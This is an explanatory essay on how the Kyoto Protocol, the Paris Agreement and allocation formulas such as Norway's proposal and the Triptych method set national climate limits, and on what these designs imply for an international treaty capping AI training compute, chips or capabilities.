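# Allocation Formulas or Self-Set Pledges: What Climate Treaties Teach About International Limits on AI

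## How Kyoto and Paris set national limits, and what a limit on AI would be

An international limit on artificial intelligence would be an agreement among governments to restrict AI development, for example by capping the computation used to train a new model or by banning systems above a certain level of ability. The agreement would have to specify what each country may do. Governments could set a total and divide it with an allocation formula, which computes each country's share from indicators such as income or population. They could instead use pledge and review, in which each country submits a self-set pledge, a commitment it chooses for itself, other countries examine it, and new pledges follow at fixed intervals. Or they could adopt a common rule, which is the same commitment for every country.

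Climate negotiators have worked on the same problem for greenhouse gases since the early 1990s. Their two main treaties are the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which gave rich countries binding targets, and the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which every country sets its own target. Commentators usually call Kyoto "top-down" and Paris "bottom-up". Kyoto's targets came from bargaining between governments, not from a formula, so the later move to pledges does not show that formulas were tried and failed.

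### The 1992 convention and its list of rich countries

Both treaties belong to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which was adopted in May 1992 and came into force in March 1994. A framework convention sets out a general goal, some principles and a set of institutions, and leaves specific limits to later treaties. The UNFCCC's goal is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (United Nations, 1992). The text doesn't define that level as a temperature or a tonnage, so in 1992 governments had no agreed total to divide. They did create a Conference of the Parties, which meets every year to continue negotiations, with a permanent secretariat and two standing bodies under it, one for scientific advice and one for implementation.

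The convention's principle for sharing the work is "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All countries must act, but not all equally, and developed countries should take the lead. The preamble gives the reasons, which are that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and those countries' share would grow as they met their people's needs. The principle combines two grounds for expecting more of a country, its responsibility for the problem and its capacity to act, and the two don't always apply to the same countries. A state that grew rich recently, for example, may have the money to act but a short history of emissions. The convention has no rule for weighing the two grounds, so anyone turning the principle into a formula has to choose the weights.

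The convention put differentiation into practice through a list, Annex I, of the countries that counted as industrialised in 1992: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and most of Europe, including Russia and other formerly communist economies. Every party took on general duties, and Annex I parties accepted more specific ones. The richer Annex I parties, also listed in Annex II, agreed to help pay developing countries' costs. The formerly communist ones were allowed some flexibility, including in which past emissions level they used as a reference. Under Article 4, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether the promised money and technology arrive, a condition they have cited ever since.

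Countries are not automatically added to Annex I when their incomes pass a certain threshold. South Korea and Singapore were outside it in 1992 and still are.

### Kyoto: a budget for each country with a target

The Kyoto Protocol set individual binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging five per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*. A negotiating draft in the UNFCCC archive has a collective cut of six per cent instead, so even the total changed during the talks.

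Each target worked as a budget. Annex B of the protocol lists a percentage for every country with a target, and a multiplication turned that percentage into the country's "assigned amount" for the five-year commitment period:

assigned amount = 5 × target percentage × base-year emissions

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 per cent could therefore emit 460 million tonnes between 2008 and 2012. It could divide that total among the years as it liked, so one cold winter would not decide whether it complied. It could also emit more if it covered the excess by buying unused allowances from another country with a target, or credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere. This arithmetic is the closest thing to a formula in Kyoto, and it only converts percentages into tonnes.

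Developing countries joined the Kyoto Protocol without emissions limits. It had 192 parties by 2020, but fewer than 40 had a limit in the first period. Scholars of treaties distinguish participation, how many parties join an agreement, from depth, how much each does beyond what it would have done anyway. Kyoto shows that a list of members can overstate participation, since most of its members had no limit.

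Expert teams checked the emissions inventory of each country with a target, and a Compliance Committee handled the problems they found. One branch of the committee gave advice and another could impose consequences. A country that exceeded its assigned amount had to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period, write a plan for getting back within its limit, and stop selling allowances.

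This rule was weaker in practice than on paper. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in a later period, but governments still had to negotiate the targets for that period, and any of them could leave the protocol. The United States never ratified it. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later; its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of staying at 14 billion dollars. A second commitment period ended on 31 December 2020, the same day the amendment that created it took legal effect.

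### The Paris cycle, step by step

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* has the shared number that the 1992 convention lacked. Its parties aim to hold warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. Nothing in the treaty converts that goal into national figures. Each country sets its own figure in a nationally determined contribution (NDC), the official name for its self-set pledge, and a repeating cycle surrounds the pledge:

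1. *Pledge.* The country prepares its NDC and sends it to the secretariat, which records it in a public registry. The country chooses the kind of target as well as the size. Developed countries "should" adopt absolute cuts across the whole economy, while developing countries are free to start with something looser and move towards such targets over time. Most NDCs include a part that depends on outside conditions, such as foreign funding.
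2. *Reporting.* The country regularly submits an inventory of its emissions, using methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has accepted, along with the information that others need to track its progress. The later rulebook made this a report every two years, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it.
3. *Expert review.* Technical experts check the report against the guidelines, consider how the country is carrying out its pledge, and identify areas for improvement. The country also takes part in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in practice a session where other governments ask questions.
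4. *Global stocktake.* Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties assess their collective progress towards the treaty's goals.
5. *New pledge.* Each country submits another NDC every five years, which the stocktake is meant to inform. The new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the old one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". A country may also strengthen its pledge at any time in between.

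The 2023 stocktake thus fed into the pledges due in 2025, and the 2028 stocktake comes before those due in 2030.

The experts compare each country's actions with its own pledge, and the stocktake compares all countries' combined efforts with the temperature goal. No one officially compares a single country's pledge with what that country ought to have pledged. Outsiders do this by computing fair-share benchmarks, which are estimates of what a country should pledge under a stated principle of fairness. Under the Paris Agreement, formulas are still used mainly in these unofficial benchmarks.

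### What is binding in Paris

Paris is a treaty, but it binds its parties mostly to procedures. The text uses "shall" for legal duties and "should" or "are encouraged to" for provisions that aren't binding. Each party shall prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs, submit one every five years, report its emissions and undergo review. Developed countries shall also provide finance to developing ones, though Article 9 doesn't specify an amount.

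Each country decides the size of its pledge and has no legal duty to reach it. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their NDCs. This obliges them to try, so a government that adopts real measures and still misses its target has not breached it. The article also says that each new pledge "will" go further than the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. "Will" reads more like an expectation than a duty, and the country itself is the first judge of its highest possible ambition.

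Near the end of the Paris conference, the American legal team noticed that the draft said "shall" instead of "should" in the sentence on developed countries' emission cuts, which would have made the cuts a legal obligation. The French hosts corrected it as a typographical error. Because the agreement then had no legally binding emission or finance targets, the US president could join without going back to the Senate.

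A committee under Article 15 oversees compliance with the binding duties, and the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Paris has no equivalent of Kyoto's 30 per cent surcharge. Leaving is also fairly simple. A party can give notice once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement still had 194 parties at that point.

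### Two questions inside "top-down"

The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" each cover both who chooses a target and how binding it is, which a treaty designer can decide separately. Kyoto was top-down in that its targets were legally binding, but the label fits less well with how the targets were chosen, because no authority above the governments set them. Under Paris, which is bottom-up in both respects, each government chooses its own target and is not legally bound to meet it.

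| Design | Who chooses each country's number? | How binding is the number? |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Governments, by bargaining over each country's target | Legally binding, with penalties for going over |
| Paris Agreement | Each country for itself | Not binding; the duties to pledge, report and undergo review are |
| Pure allocation formula | The formula, once governments have agreed on it | Open: it could fix legal quotas or only supply a benchmark |
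| Common rule | Governments jointly, with one number for all | Open, though most proposals would make it binding |

Formulas and common rules are only methods of choosing limits, so they leave the second column open. The same formula could set a quota enforced by fines or a figure for newspapers to print next to a country's pledge. Self-set pledges could also be binding, if countries accepted legal liability for the numbers they chose. The Paris Agreement itself provides for allocated numbers in one case. Countries that act jointly, as the members of the European Union do, decide how to divide emissions among themselves, but they must notify the secretariat of the level allocated to each country, and each is then responsible for its own level.

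A plain comparison of the two treaties can prove little, because between 1997 and 2015 governments changed who chose the numbers, how binding they were and which countries had them. If Paris did better or worse than Kyoto, any of those changes could be the reason. Neither treaty used a formula to set national targets or put all its members under one common number, so neither directly tests those designs.

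### What a limit on AI could restrict

Countries measure greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes and, under the treaties, convert different gases into a common unit. AI has no unit as obvious. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, the chips that do the computing, and what the finished model can do.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An observer can estimate it from the hardware and the length of the run. For example, if a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip achieves 40 per cent of a theoretical 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty could set a common ceiling on any single run, or it could give each country a yearly total, which would require a formula, a bargain or a pledge. A country with a modest yearly total could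 use all of it on one very large model, while a country under a per-run ceiling could train any number of models just below the ceiling. Both limits restrict an input to training rather than the capability of the model. As training methods improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model, so a fixed limit becomes looser unless someone lowers it.

Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects, and a treaty could limit how many a country may make, buy or hold. Such a limit would control the speed of training more directly than its scale. In the example above, 10,000 chips could complete the same run in 200 days. Developers use the same kinds of chips to run finished models for customers, so a limit would restrict the use of AI as well as the creation of new systems.

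Limits on measured capabilities come closest to what people worry about. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligence AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, before there is another "warning shot". Such a ban needs a test for whether a system has crossed the line or is about to, and the most direct tests require a trained model. Governments could divide a total of compute or chips among themselves, but they couldn't divide a limit on capabilities this way, because an allocation formula needs something that comes in units. A limit on capabilities would work much better as a common rule, or possibly as a set of pledges in which each country names the abilities it will not allow.

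### Whom a limit would bind

Treaties bind states, but private companies train most of the leading AI models. States would therefore apply a limit to developers through national law, much as they apply climate targets to power stations. Governments would have to decide how much freedom each state has in doing so.

A binding treaty can include a part that each party sets for itself, as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. Parties must address the risks from private developers, but they may choose how. In declarations in the treaty record, Norway said it will apply the convention's principles and obligations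 to private actors, the European Union said it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures".

A treaty with national totals would also need a rule for which country a training run counts against. Under the climate treaties, emissions generally count against the country where they occur. An AI company may have its headquarters in one country and rent a data centre in another, so a national compute budget would cover quite different training runs depending on whether the rule followed the headquarters or the data centre.

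### No treaty limiting frontier AI is in force

As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, is in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI isn't in force either. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's member states. By 23 October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU's ratification does not count towards the required three because the EU is not a member state of the Council. If the convention entered into force, it would commit its parties to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it would not cap compute or chips.

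During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration in favour of binding government oversight of frontier models, which more than 20 states and the EU signed, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The same week, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt" to AI development and suggested exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar compares the idea to the climate convention, a broad treaty with principles and institutions that governments could build on. If an AI convention followed that model closely, national limits would come later. The climate convention took effect in 1994, but Kyoto's targets did not become law until 2005.

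## The case for dividing a limit by formula

The 1992 climate convention left open how to weigh responsibility against capability. Supporters of allocation formulas want governments to agree on a rule for this first, and then calculate national limits from it. Torvanger and Godal (2004) argue in *An Evaluation of Pre-Kyoto Differentiation Proposals for National Greenhouse Gas Abatement Targets* that Kyoto's way of setting targets is unlikely to be enough for later rounds and that negotiators need a more systematic method.

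The basic argument for a formula is that it divides a total governments have already fixed, so the shares add up to that total. If governments set their own pledges instead, the sum is known only afterwards and may be too high. This matters most where the danger depends on the total, as warming depends on global emissions.

A formula also treats similar countries alike. Two countries with the same income, population and emissions get the same limit, even if one has a much better negotiating team. A country that develops late can enter its own figures and make a reasoned claim, whereas a division based on past use would leave it with very little. A formula leaves less to bargain over. Kyoto's negotiators had to settle percentages for nearly forty parties. With a formula, they would have had to settle only a total and perhaps three weights, and a government that wanted a different weight would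 have had to defend a change that affected everyone.

### Norway's formula

Norway put forward a formula of this kind in November 1996, a year before the Kyoto conference. It is one of 17 proposals for unequal targets that Ringius, Torvanger and Underdal (2000), in *Burden Differentiation*, collected from the period. Governments would first set an overall cut for a group of countries, such as the industrialised ones, and then calculate each country's cut:

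Yᵢ = A × [x(Bᵢ/B) + y(Cᵢ/C) + z(Dᵢ/D)]

Yᵢ is the percentage by which country i must reduce its emissions. Bᵢ is its emissions per unit of GDP, Cᵢ is its GDP per person and Dᵢ is its emissions per person, while B, C and D are the averages for the group. The weights x, y and z add up to one, and A is a scale factor that makes the national cuts produce the agreed overall cut.

A country that is average on all three indicators has a ratio of one for each, so its cut is A per cent whatever the weights. Suppose that A is 10, and that a country emits 1.5 times the average per unit of GDP but has only 0.8 times the average income. Its emissions per person are then 1.2 times the average (1.5 × 0.8). With equal weights, its cut is 11.7 per cent. If emissions per unit of GDP count for half and the other two indicators for a quarter each, its cut is 12.5 per cent. Because the ratio for emissions per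 person is always the product of the other two, the formula depends on only two facts about each country.

Governments would calculate A last. If kᵢ is the value of the square bracket for country i, sᵢ is its share of the group's emissions and T is the agreed overall cut in per cent, then

A = T / Σ sᵢkᵢ

Without a step like this, the shares a formula assigns may not add up to the intended total. In October 1997, Japan proposed that industrialised countries cut emissions by 5 per cent, but that a country with below-average emissions per person or per unit of GDP could make a proportionally smaller cut. No other country would have made up the difference. Ringius and colleagues point out that many countries are below average on at least one measure, so the group as a whole would have cut by less than 5 per cent.

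Formulas also differ in their starting point, which can matter more than their weights. Norway's formula sets percentage cuts from past emissions, so heavy emitters can keep large allowances. A formula can instead start from zero and divide a total among countries. *Annex I Differentiation Proposals*, by Reiner and Jacoby, compared the two approaches using a model of the world economy. Under the proposals for percentage cuts, the United States kept between 44 and 49 per cent of the emissions allowed to the rich countries of the OECD. When a world total was divided by population, its share fell to 32 per cent, and it had to cut emissions to more than 70 per cent below 1990 levels by 2010. When the same total was divided by GDP, no OECD region had to go below its projected emissions.

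### The Triptych method

Norway's formula uses national averages, which hide differences between economies. A country may have high emissions because it makes steel for its neighbours, or because it has coal and no rivers to dam for power. The Triptych method, which researchers at Utrecht University developed for the Dutch government in 1996, tries to account for such differences. Two of the researchers describe it in *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change* (Phylipsen and Blok, 2013). The method is named after three-panel paintings and has one part for each of the three arguments that were then holding up talks within the European Union. Some countries said they had more heavy industry than others, some that they depended on coal, and some that they were poorer and needed room to grow.

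For power generation, the calculation assumes that electricity demand grows by 1 per cent a year instead of the projected 1.5, with some extra allowance for Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. It then sets minimum shares for renewable energy and for plants that produce both heat and power, and maximum shares for coal and oil. It takes each country's nuclear plans as given and fills the remaining demand with natural gas.

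The method requires every country's heavy industry to improve its energy efficiency at the same yearly rate, though it assumes that production will grow faster in poorer countries. The researchers wanted to ask more of countries with inefficient factories, but they lacked the data.

The third part covers homes, transport, services, farming and light industry, where emissions depend largely on population and how people live. Here emissions per person move in a straight line from each country's 1990 level to one common level by 2030. A country's figure for 2010 is its level on that line multiplied by its projected population. If the common level is 2 tonnes per person, a country that starts at 3 tonnes gets 2.5 tonnes per person for 2010, because that year is halfway between 1990 and 2030.

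Adding the three results gives the national limit. In the main calculation, Spain was allowed 78.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from power stations, up from 68 million in 1990, 59.7 million from heavy industry, up from about 53 million, and 106.1 million from everything else, up from about 102 million. Its limit was therefore 244.4 million tonnes, 9.6 per cent above its 1990 emissions. Britain's was 19.9 per cent below its 1990 emissions, mainly because the limits on coal reduced its power emissions by almost 30 per cent. The sector figures were used only to calculate the total, and each government would have been free to make its cuts in any sector.

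The Triptych has no explicit weights, but its caps on coal, efficiency rate and convergence level affect how it divides cuts among countries, as weights would. A tighter cap on coal requires larger cuts from Germany and Britain, and a lower convergence level requires larger cuts from countries whose people drive a lot and heat large houses.

### How the European Union divided its target

The European Union is the best example of governments using a formula to share out a climate target. In 1996 its 15 members needed a joint position for the Kyoto talks, but they disagreed about how large the cut in emissions should be and whether every member should make the same one. Ireland, which held the EU presidency, hosted a workshop for negotiators in Dublin that September. Professional facilitators asked them to mark their views anonymously by placing stickers on wall charts. The negotiators were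 surprised to find that they agreed on a joint cut of around 15 per cent by 2010, with different targets for different countries.

A second workshop followed in January 1997 at Zeist in the Netherlands, which had taken over the presidency. The Utrecht researchers presented the Triptych results and recalculated them on the spot when a negotiator raised a special circumstance. During the process they tested the effect of being an island, burning peat, heating truck cabins in the Nordic winter and printing a lot of banknotes. Most countries had arrived convinced that their circumstances entitled them to higher emissions, and the tests showed them how much each circumstance mattered. The negotiators also wrote down anonymously what they thought each country should contribute, then saw one another's answers. At the end they asked the Dutch presidency to propose a division, which it discussed with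 each government separately. Ministers agreed on a version in March 1997.

The governments' original offers added up to a cut of 3 per cent. The national targets in the March agreement added up to 10 per cent, and ministers left the other five points of their 15 per cent position for later. According to Phylipsen and Blok, most countries that had offered less than the Triptych result raised their offers by about ten percentage points, and Ireland by about twenty. France, Greece and Portugal hardly changed their offers. The Triptych result was a cut of 12.9 per cent for France and an increase of 19.4 per cent for Portugal. Reiner and Jacoby report that in the March agreement France had no cut and Portugal had an increase of 40 per cent.

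At Kyoto the EU accepted a cut of 8 per cent in six gases, so it had to divide the target among its members again. The Utrecht group updated its calculations, but Britain, which held the EU presidency in the first half of 1998, did not use them. The changes depended more on which countries seemed to have contributed least in the previous round. The final targets, agreed in June 1998, ranged from a 28 per cent cut for Luxembourg to a 27 per cent increase for Portugal.

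| Country | Triptych, main calculation | June 1998 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −20.8% | −28% |
| Germany | −21.7% | −21% |
| United Kingdom | −19.9% | −12.5% |
| France | −12.9% | 0% |
| Greece | −3% | +25% |
| Spain | +9.6% | +15% |
| Portugal | +19.4% | +27% |
| Sweden | +21% | +4% |
| EU total | −12.9% | −8% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only carbon dioxide and sets a tighter overall limit. If ministers had loosened every Triptych figure by the same amount, each would have risen by about five points. Spain, Portugal and Britain ended up within three points of that. Greece was allowed about 23 points more and France about eight more, while Luxembourg was allowed about 12 points less and Sweden about 22 less. Sweden's Triptych figure was generous because the country planned to close its nuclear reactors, which raised its power emissions fivefold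 in the calculation. Ministers kept the general pattern of the Triptych, with increases for Spain and Portugal and large cuts for Germany, but they didn't treat its figures as binding.

It is hard to say how much the formula contributed. Phylipsen and Blok, who helped invent the method, give much of the credit to the workshops. The negotiators also had a study of which cuts were feasible at reasonable cost, which probably made them bolder. The March 1997 targets were also fairly easy to promise, because they were an opening position conditional on similar efforts by other rich countries.

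In 2008 the EU came closer to letting a formula decide. It needed national targets for 2020 for emissions outside its carbon market, mainly from transport, buildings and farming. The European Commission, the EU's executive, based them on GDP per person. A country at the EU average had to cut emissions by 12 per cent from 2005 levels, the richest countries had to cut by 20 per cent, and Bulgaria, the poorest, could increase them by 20 per cent. The other countries' targets lay on straight lines between these points, so a country with GDP per person halfway between Bulgaria's and the average could increase its emissions by 4 per cent. Negotiators later left this division largely unchanged. Governments that worried about costs won more freedom to use foreign emission credits and more free allowances for their industries. The Commission had also made the formula easier to accept by using 2005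 as the base year, which helped countries whose emissions had grown most since 1990.

### A compute budget for three countries

An invented example shows how a formula could divide a limit on AI. Countries P, Q and R agree that together they will use no more than 10²⁷ FLOP a year for training AI models, which is what they use now. P is rich and does most of the training, Q is populous and growing, and R is small and wealthy. They divide the budget from zero, using each country's share of their combined population, GDP and current training compute:

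country's share = w₁ × population share + w₂ × GDP share + w₃ × compute share

In the first set of weights, current compute counts for 60 per cent and the other two indicators for 20 per cent each. The second set gives the 60 per cent to population instead.

| Country | Population | GDP | Current compute | Budget share, first weights | Budget share, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 50% | 75% | 59% | 37% |
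| Q | 70% | 30% | 20% | 32% | 52% |
| R | 10% | 20% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

P's share under the first weights, for example, is 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.6 × 75 = 59 per cent. The shares add up to 100 per cent under both sets because each indicator does. P has to reduce its training from 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 5.9 × 10²⁶ under the first set or 3.7 × 10²⁶ under the second. The difference between the two limits is about three training runs of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the 100-day run on 20,000 chips described earlier. R's share would allow only one such run under either set, so R has little reason to care which set the others choose.

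Suppose a fourth country joins, with the same population, GDP and compute as R. Under the first weights, R and the newcomer would each get 8 per cent, and P and Q would fall to about 55 and 29 per cent. The newcomer wouldn't have to ask anyone for a favour, but the others would have to give up some of their compute or agree to raise the total.

### Each country prefers its own weights

The main objection to formulas is that each country will favour the weights that give it the largest share. P would want the budget divided by current compute alone, which would give it 75 per cent. Q would want it divided by population alone, which would give it 70 per cent, and R would prefer GDP. Each country can calculate its share under any set of weights before it agrees to a formula, so they may argue about the weights just as they would have argued about the shares.

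Much the same happened before Kyoto. Norway suggested giving emissions per unit of GDP more weight than the other two indicators in its formula. Reiner and Jacoby found that Norway would benefit substantially if that indicator had half the weight, and would benefit more if the weight were higher. Iceland, which gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower and geothermal energy, proposed a version with a fourth term that rewarded renewable energy, according to a UNFCCC compilation of January 1997. Russia, which has the largest land area of any country, favoured counting emissions per square kilometre. Canada, in a submission to the UNFCCC, opposed any link between targets and emissions per unit of GDP, arguing that no readily available data could show whether a high figure meant that a country was wasting energy. New Zealand predicted that the search for a formula would lead to "special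 pleading".

Supporters reply that a formula is meant to help negotiators, who still make the final decision. *Sharing the Burden of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (Jansen, Battjes and colleagues, 2001) argues that rules add structure to the talks and show what each proposal would mean in numbers. Governments also had more in common than their choice of indicators suggests. Of the 17 proposals that Ringius and colleagues reviewed, at least ten appealed to responsibility for causing the problem, at least eight to the ability to pay and at least eight to need. A government that accepts these principles can still choose a convenient indicator, but it has to explain how the indicator reflects one of them. A formula also makes compromise easier. For example, if P and Q weighted current compute and population equally and ignored GDP, P would get 47.5 per cent of the budget, Q 45 per cent and R 7.5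 per cent.

Trading can make the choice of formula matter even less. In Reiner and Jacoby's model, each rich region's losses depended considerably on the formula when it had to make all its cuts at home. When countries could trade emission permits worldwide, the formula made almost no difference to those losses, because rich countries bought cheap reductions in poorer ones.

This reply is persuasive up to a point, but governments will not necessarily accept the formulas that analysts rate highly. In *Burden Differentiation*, Torvanger and Ringius (2000) scored six methods on fairness and practicality. The Triptych tied for first with a method that their own research project had helped to develop, and the Japanese and French proposals came last. Yet when Torvanger and Godal ranked proposals by how closely they resembled the Kyoto Protocol's targets, the Japanese proposal came first, the French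 came second, and dividing emissions equally per person came last.

The EU also had advantages that other groups of countries may lack. Its members had already agreed that poorer countries should catch up with richer ones, and they paid into common funds for that purpose. Independent researchers did the calculations, and the negotiators never had the spreadsheets. Phylipsen and Blok think that negotiators who had them would each have adjusted the settings to benefit their own country. Canada's government considered using the Triptych to divide its Kyoto target among the provinces, but those with high emissions and large economies refused to pursue the idea, and the provinces later set their own strategies.

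## The case for self-set pledges with review

Sovereign governments can reject a formula as easily as Canada's provinces did. Supporters of self-set pledges therefore start from what each government is willing to offer, and rely on review and repeated rounds of pledging to improve the offers. Diplomats were calling this idea "pledge and review" long before the Paris Agreement, during the talks on the 1992 climate convention, as Bodansky (2011) recounts in *A Tale of Two Architectures*. That convention obliges every party to draw up its own national programme and report on it.

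### States join what they can shape

Many countries don't want a climate treaty that binds all the large emitters at once. Bodansky, an international lawyer, finds this puzzling because the standard theory of collective action says countries hold back on climate when they can't be sure that others will act, so they should welcome such a treaty. In 2011 he judged that the big developing countries would rather have no deal than accept internationally defined limits, even if every other major emitter accepted them too. He also doubted that the US Senate would approve such a treaty.

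His explanation is that climate policy affects energy, farming, transport, industry and land use, so a target set abroad takes away much of a government's control over its own affairs. Many governments value that control more than the emissions cuts other countries would make in return. A self-set pledge avoids most of this loss of control.

The participation figures fit his account. Countries willing to accept Kyoto targets produced only about a quarter of the world's emissions. By mid-December 2015, 187 countries with about 95 per cent of emissions had submitted pledges for Paris, according to Keohane and Oppenheimer's *Paris* (2016). Governments could use any format and any level of detail, so they had almost no excuse for staying out. Kyoto had exposed governments to embarrassment if they missed their targets, but at Paris it was embarrassing to arrive without a pledge. Paris also took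 effect less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas Kyoto took more than seven years. In *Three Models of Global Climate Governance*, Held and Roger attribute this partly to a legal design that required states to give up little sovereignty. This evidence concerns only participation, though, and a country can find it easy to join because its pledge demands little.

### A pledge with domestic roots is easier to keep

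American negotiators went to Kyoto with instructions, at least in theory, to accept nothing stricter than holding emissions at 1990 levels. Under pressure to get a deal, they agreed to a 7 per cent cut, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Keohane and Oppenheimer count this way of setting targets among Kyoto's fatal flaws, because the targets were precise but domestic politics had little influence on them.

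With self-set pledges, a government first works out what its ministries, industries and legislature will accept, and then announces the result abroad. Bodansky writes that such pledges "grow out of, and reflect, domestic policies". Keohane and Oppenheimer expect them to meet less opposition at home, which should make them somewhat easier to carry out.

Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, argues that national policy was advancing while the global talks were stuck. He cites a survey that counted 426 climate laws and policies worldwide at the time of the 2009 Copenhagen conference and 804 by the end of 2014. He thinks Kyoto had almost no effect on emissions in Russia, Canada or Australia, and that even in the European Union domestic pressure probably mattered more than the treaty. On this view, a treaty made of national pledges builds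 on the domestic pressure that was already producing results.

Domestic support can also disappear. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, each time under a president who opposed it. A good record of kept pledges would be weak evidence for self-set pledges, since governments that choose their own targets tend to choose ones they expect to meet.

### Repeated rounds teach governments what they can do

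Negotiated targets and formulas both assume that governments know roughly what they can deliver. Sabel and Victor (2016), in *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, argue that on climate they don't. No government can predict which technologies will work, what deep cuts will cost, how long voters will support them, or how other countries will react if it falls short. A cautious government therefore prefers deadlock to a binding target it may be unable to meet.

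Their alternative is to set provisional goals, try different policies and revise the goals in light of the results. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) describes five steps. The parties first discuss a problem they all recognise, then agree on a broad goal. People with local knowledge decide how to pursue it. They report what happened, and their peers review the reports. Finally, the parties revise the goal and the methods, and the process starts again.

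Both works take the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, as a model. Its parties reassess their controls every four years with the help of expert panels. Committees of specialists in solvents, refrigerants and fire extinguishers judge whether substitutes for the harmful chemicals are good enough, and the treaty allows exceptions for essential uses that have no substitute. The parties first agreed to halve the main group of chemicals, then tightened that commitment step by step into a phase-out of most ozone-depleting substances.

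Montreal is an awkward precedent for self-set pledges. Its parties negotiated the limits together, and Bodansky uses it as an example of the top-down approach to choosing targets. It also had trade sanctions behind it. Both works argue that this kind of learning usually needs a "penalty default", a consequence so unpleasant that parties prefer to cooperate, such as exclusion from a valuable market. Paris has no such penalty. The learning argument therefore supports review and revision more than it supports letting each country choose its own number. Governments could also recalculate a formula every few years as they learned more.

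Sabel and Victor themselves called the first Paris pledges "a mess". Most arrived too late for countries to learn from one another, and few contained the information needed to compare results. They wanted governments to report on risky policies that might fail as well as on successes, and suggested that the United States, China and the EU volunteer to have their own policies reviewed first. Their later book, *Fixing the Climate*, describes Paris as at best an umbrella for experiments that happen elsewhere. The political scientist Jessica Green doubts that experiments can achieve much until governments deal with the conflict between the winners and losers from climate policy. Sabel and Victor addressed this objection in a reply to their critics.

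### Agreement need not wait for a settled view of fairness

Falkner gives much of the credit for the Paris Agreement to its avoiding the fight over how to share the cost. Binding targets had drawn the earlier talks into that fight, and he names the difficulty of finding a fair division as one important reason they failed. Under Paris, each country decides for itself how much it should do given its circumstances, which Held and Roger call "self-differentiation".

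In the AI example, countries P, Q and R could each pledge a limit instead of arguing over how to divide their 10²⁷ FLOP a year. P could offer to come down from 7.5 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, arguing that its data centres serve customers everywhere. Q could claim 3 × 10²⁶ because of its large population, and R could claim 10²⁶ to leave room for one large training run and some smaller ones. The pledges add up to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 10 per cent too much. But if the countries had waited to agree on weights, they might have had no numbers, whereas now each has a public number to report against and all three can see the size of the gap.

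Governments still have to close the gap, which raises the old question of how to share the work. Keohane and Oppenheimer accept that Paris only postponed this problem and set no date for returning to it. They think negotiators had to postpone it to make any progress, and they hope better technology will make it easier in the meantime. In a small step forward, the later Paris rulebook asks each country to explain why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious, as IISD's *The Paradox of Pledging* notes, so governments have to state a principle even though they don't have to agree on one.

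### How a pledge is supposed to lead to a stronger pledge

Held and Roger distinguish Paris from two earlier models. Kyoto was "regulatory", with binding targets. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a political deal, was "voluntary". Countries listed what they intended to do, and little followed. Held and Roger call Paris "catalytic" because the pledge is meant to set off a process. Other governments and outside groups compare the pledges, which puts pressure on countries that have offered or done too little, and those countries come back with stronger pledges. Each of these steps can fail. Falkner calls the hoped-for result "soft reciprocity", in which leading countries do more and others respond by doing more themselves.

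Comparing pledges requires specific pledges and accurate reports. In the first round, countries could submit almost anything, but the rulebook now requires those with numerical targets to state details such as the base year and what the target covers. Keohane and Oppenheimer expect that without good information, governments will break promises unnoticed and make misleading statements about whether they kept them. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, gives the example of the New York Declaration on Forests, a set of promises by governments, companies and others. Many of these promises were not kept, and there was no reporting system to reveal this.

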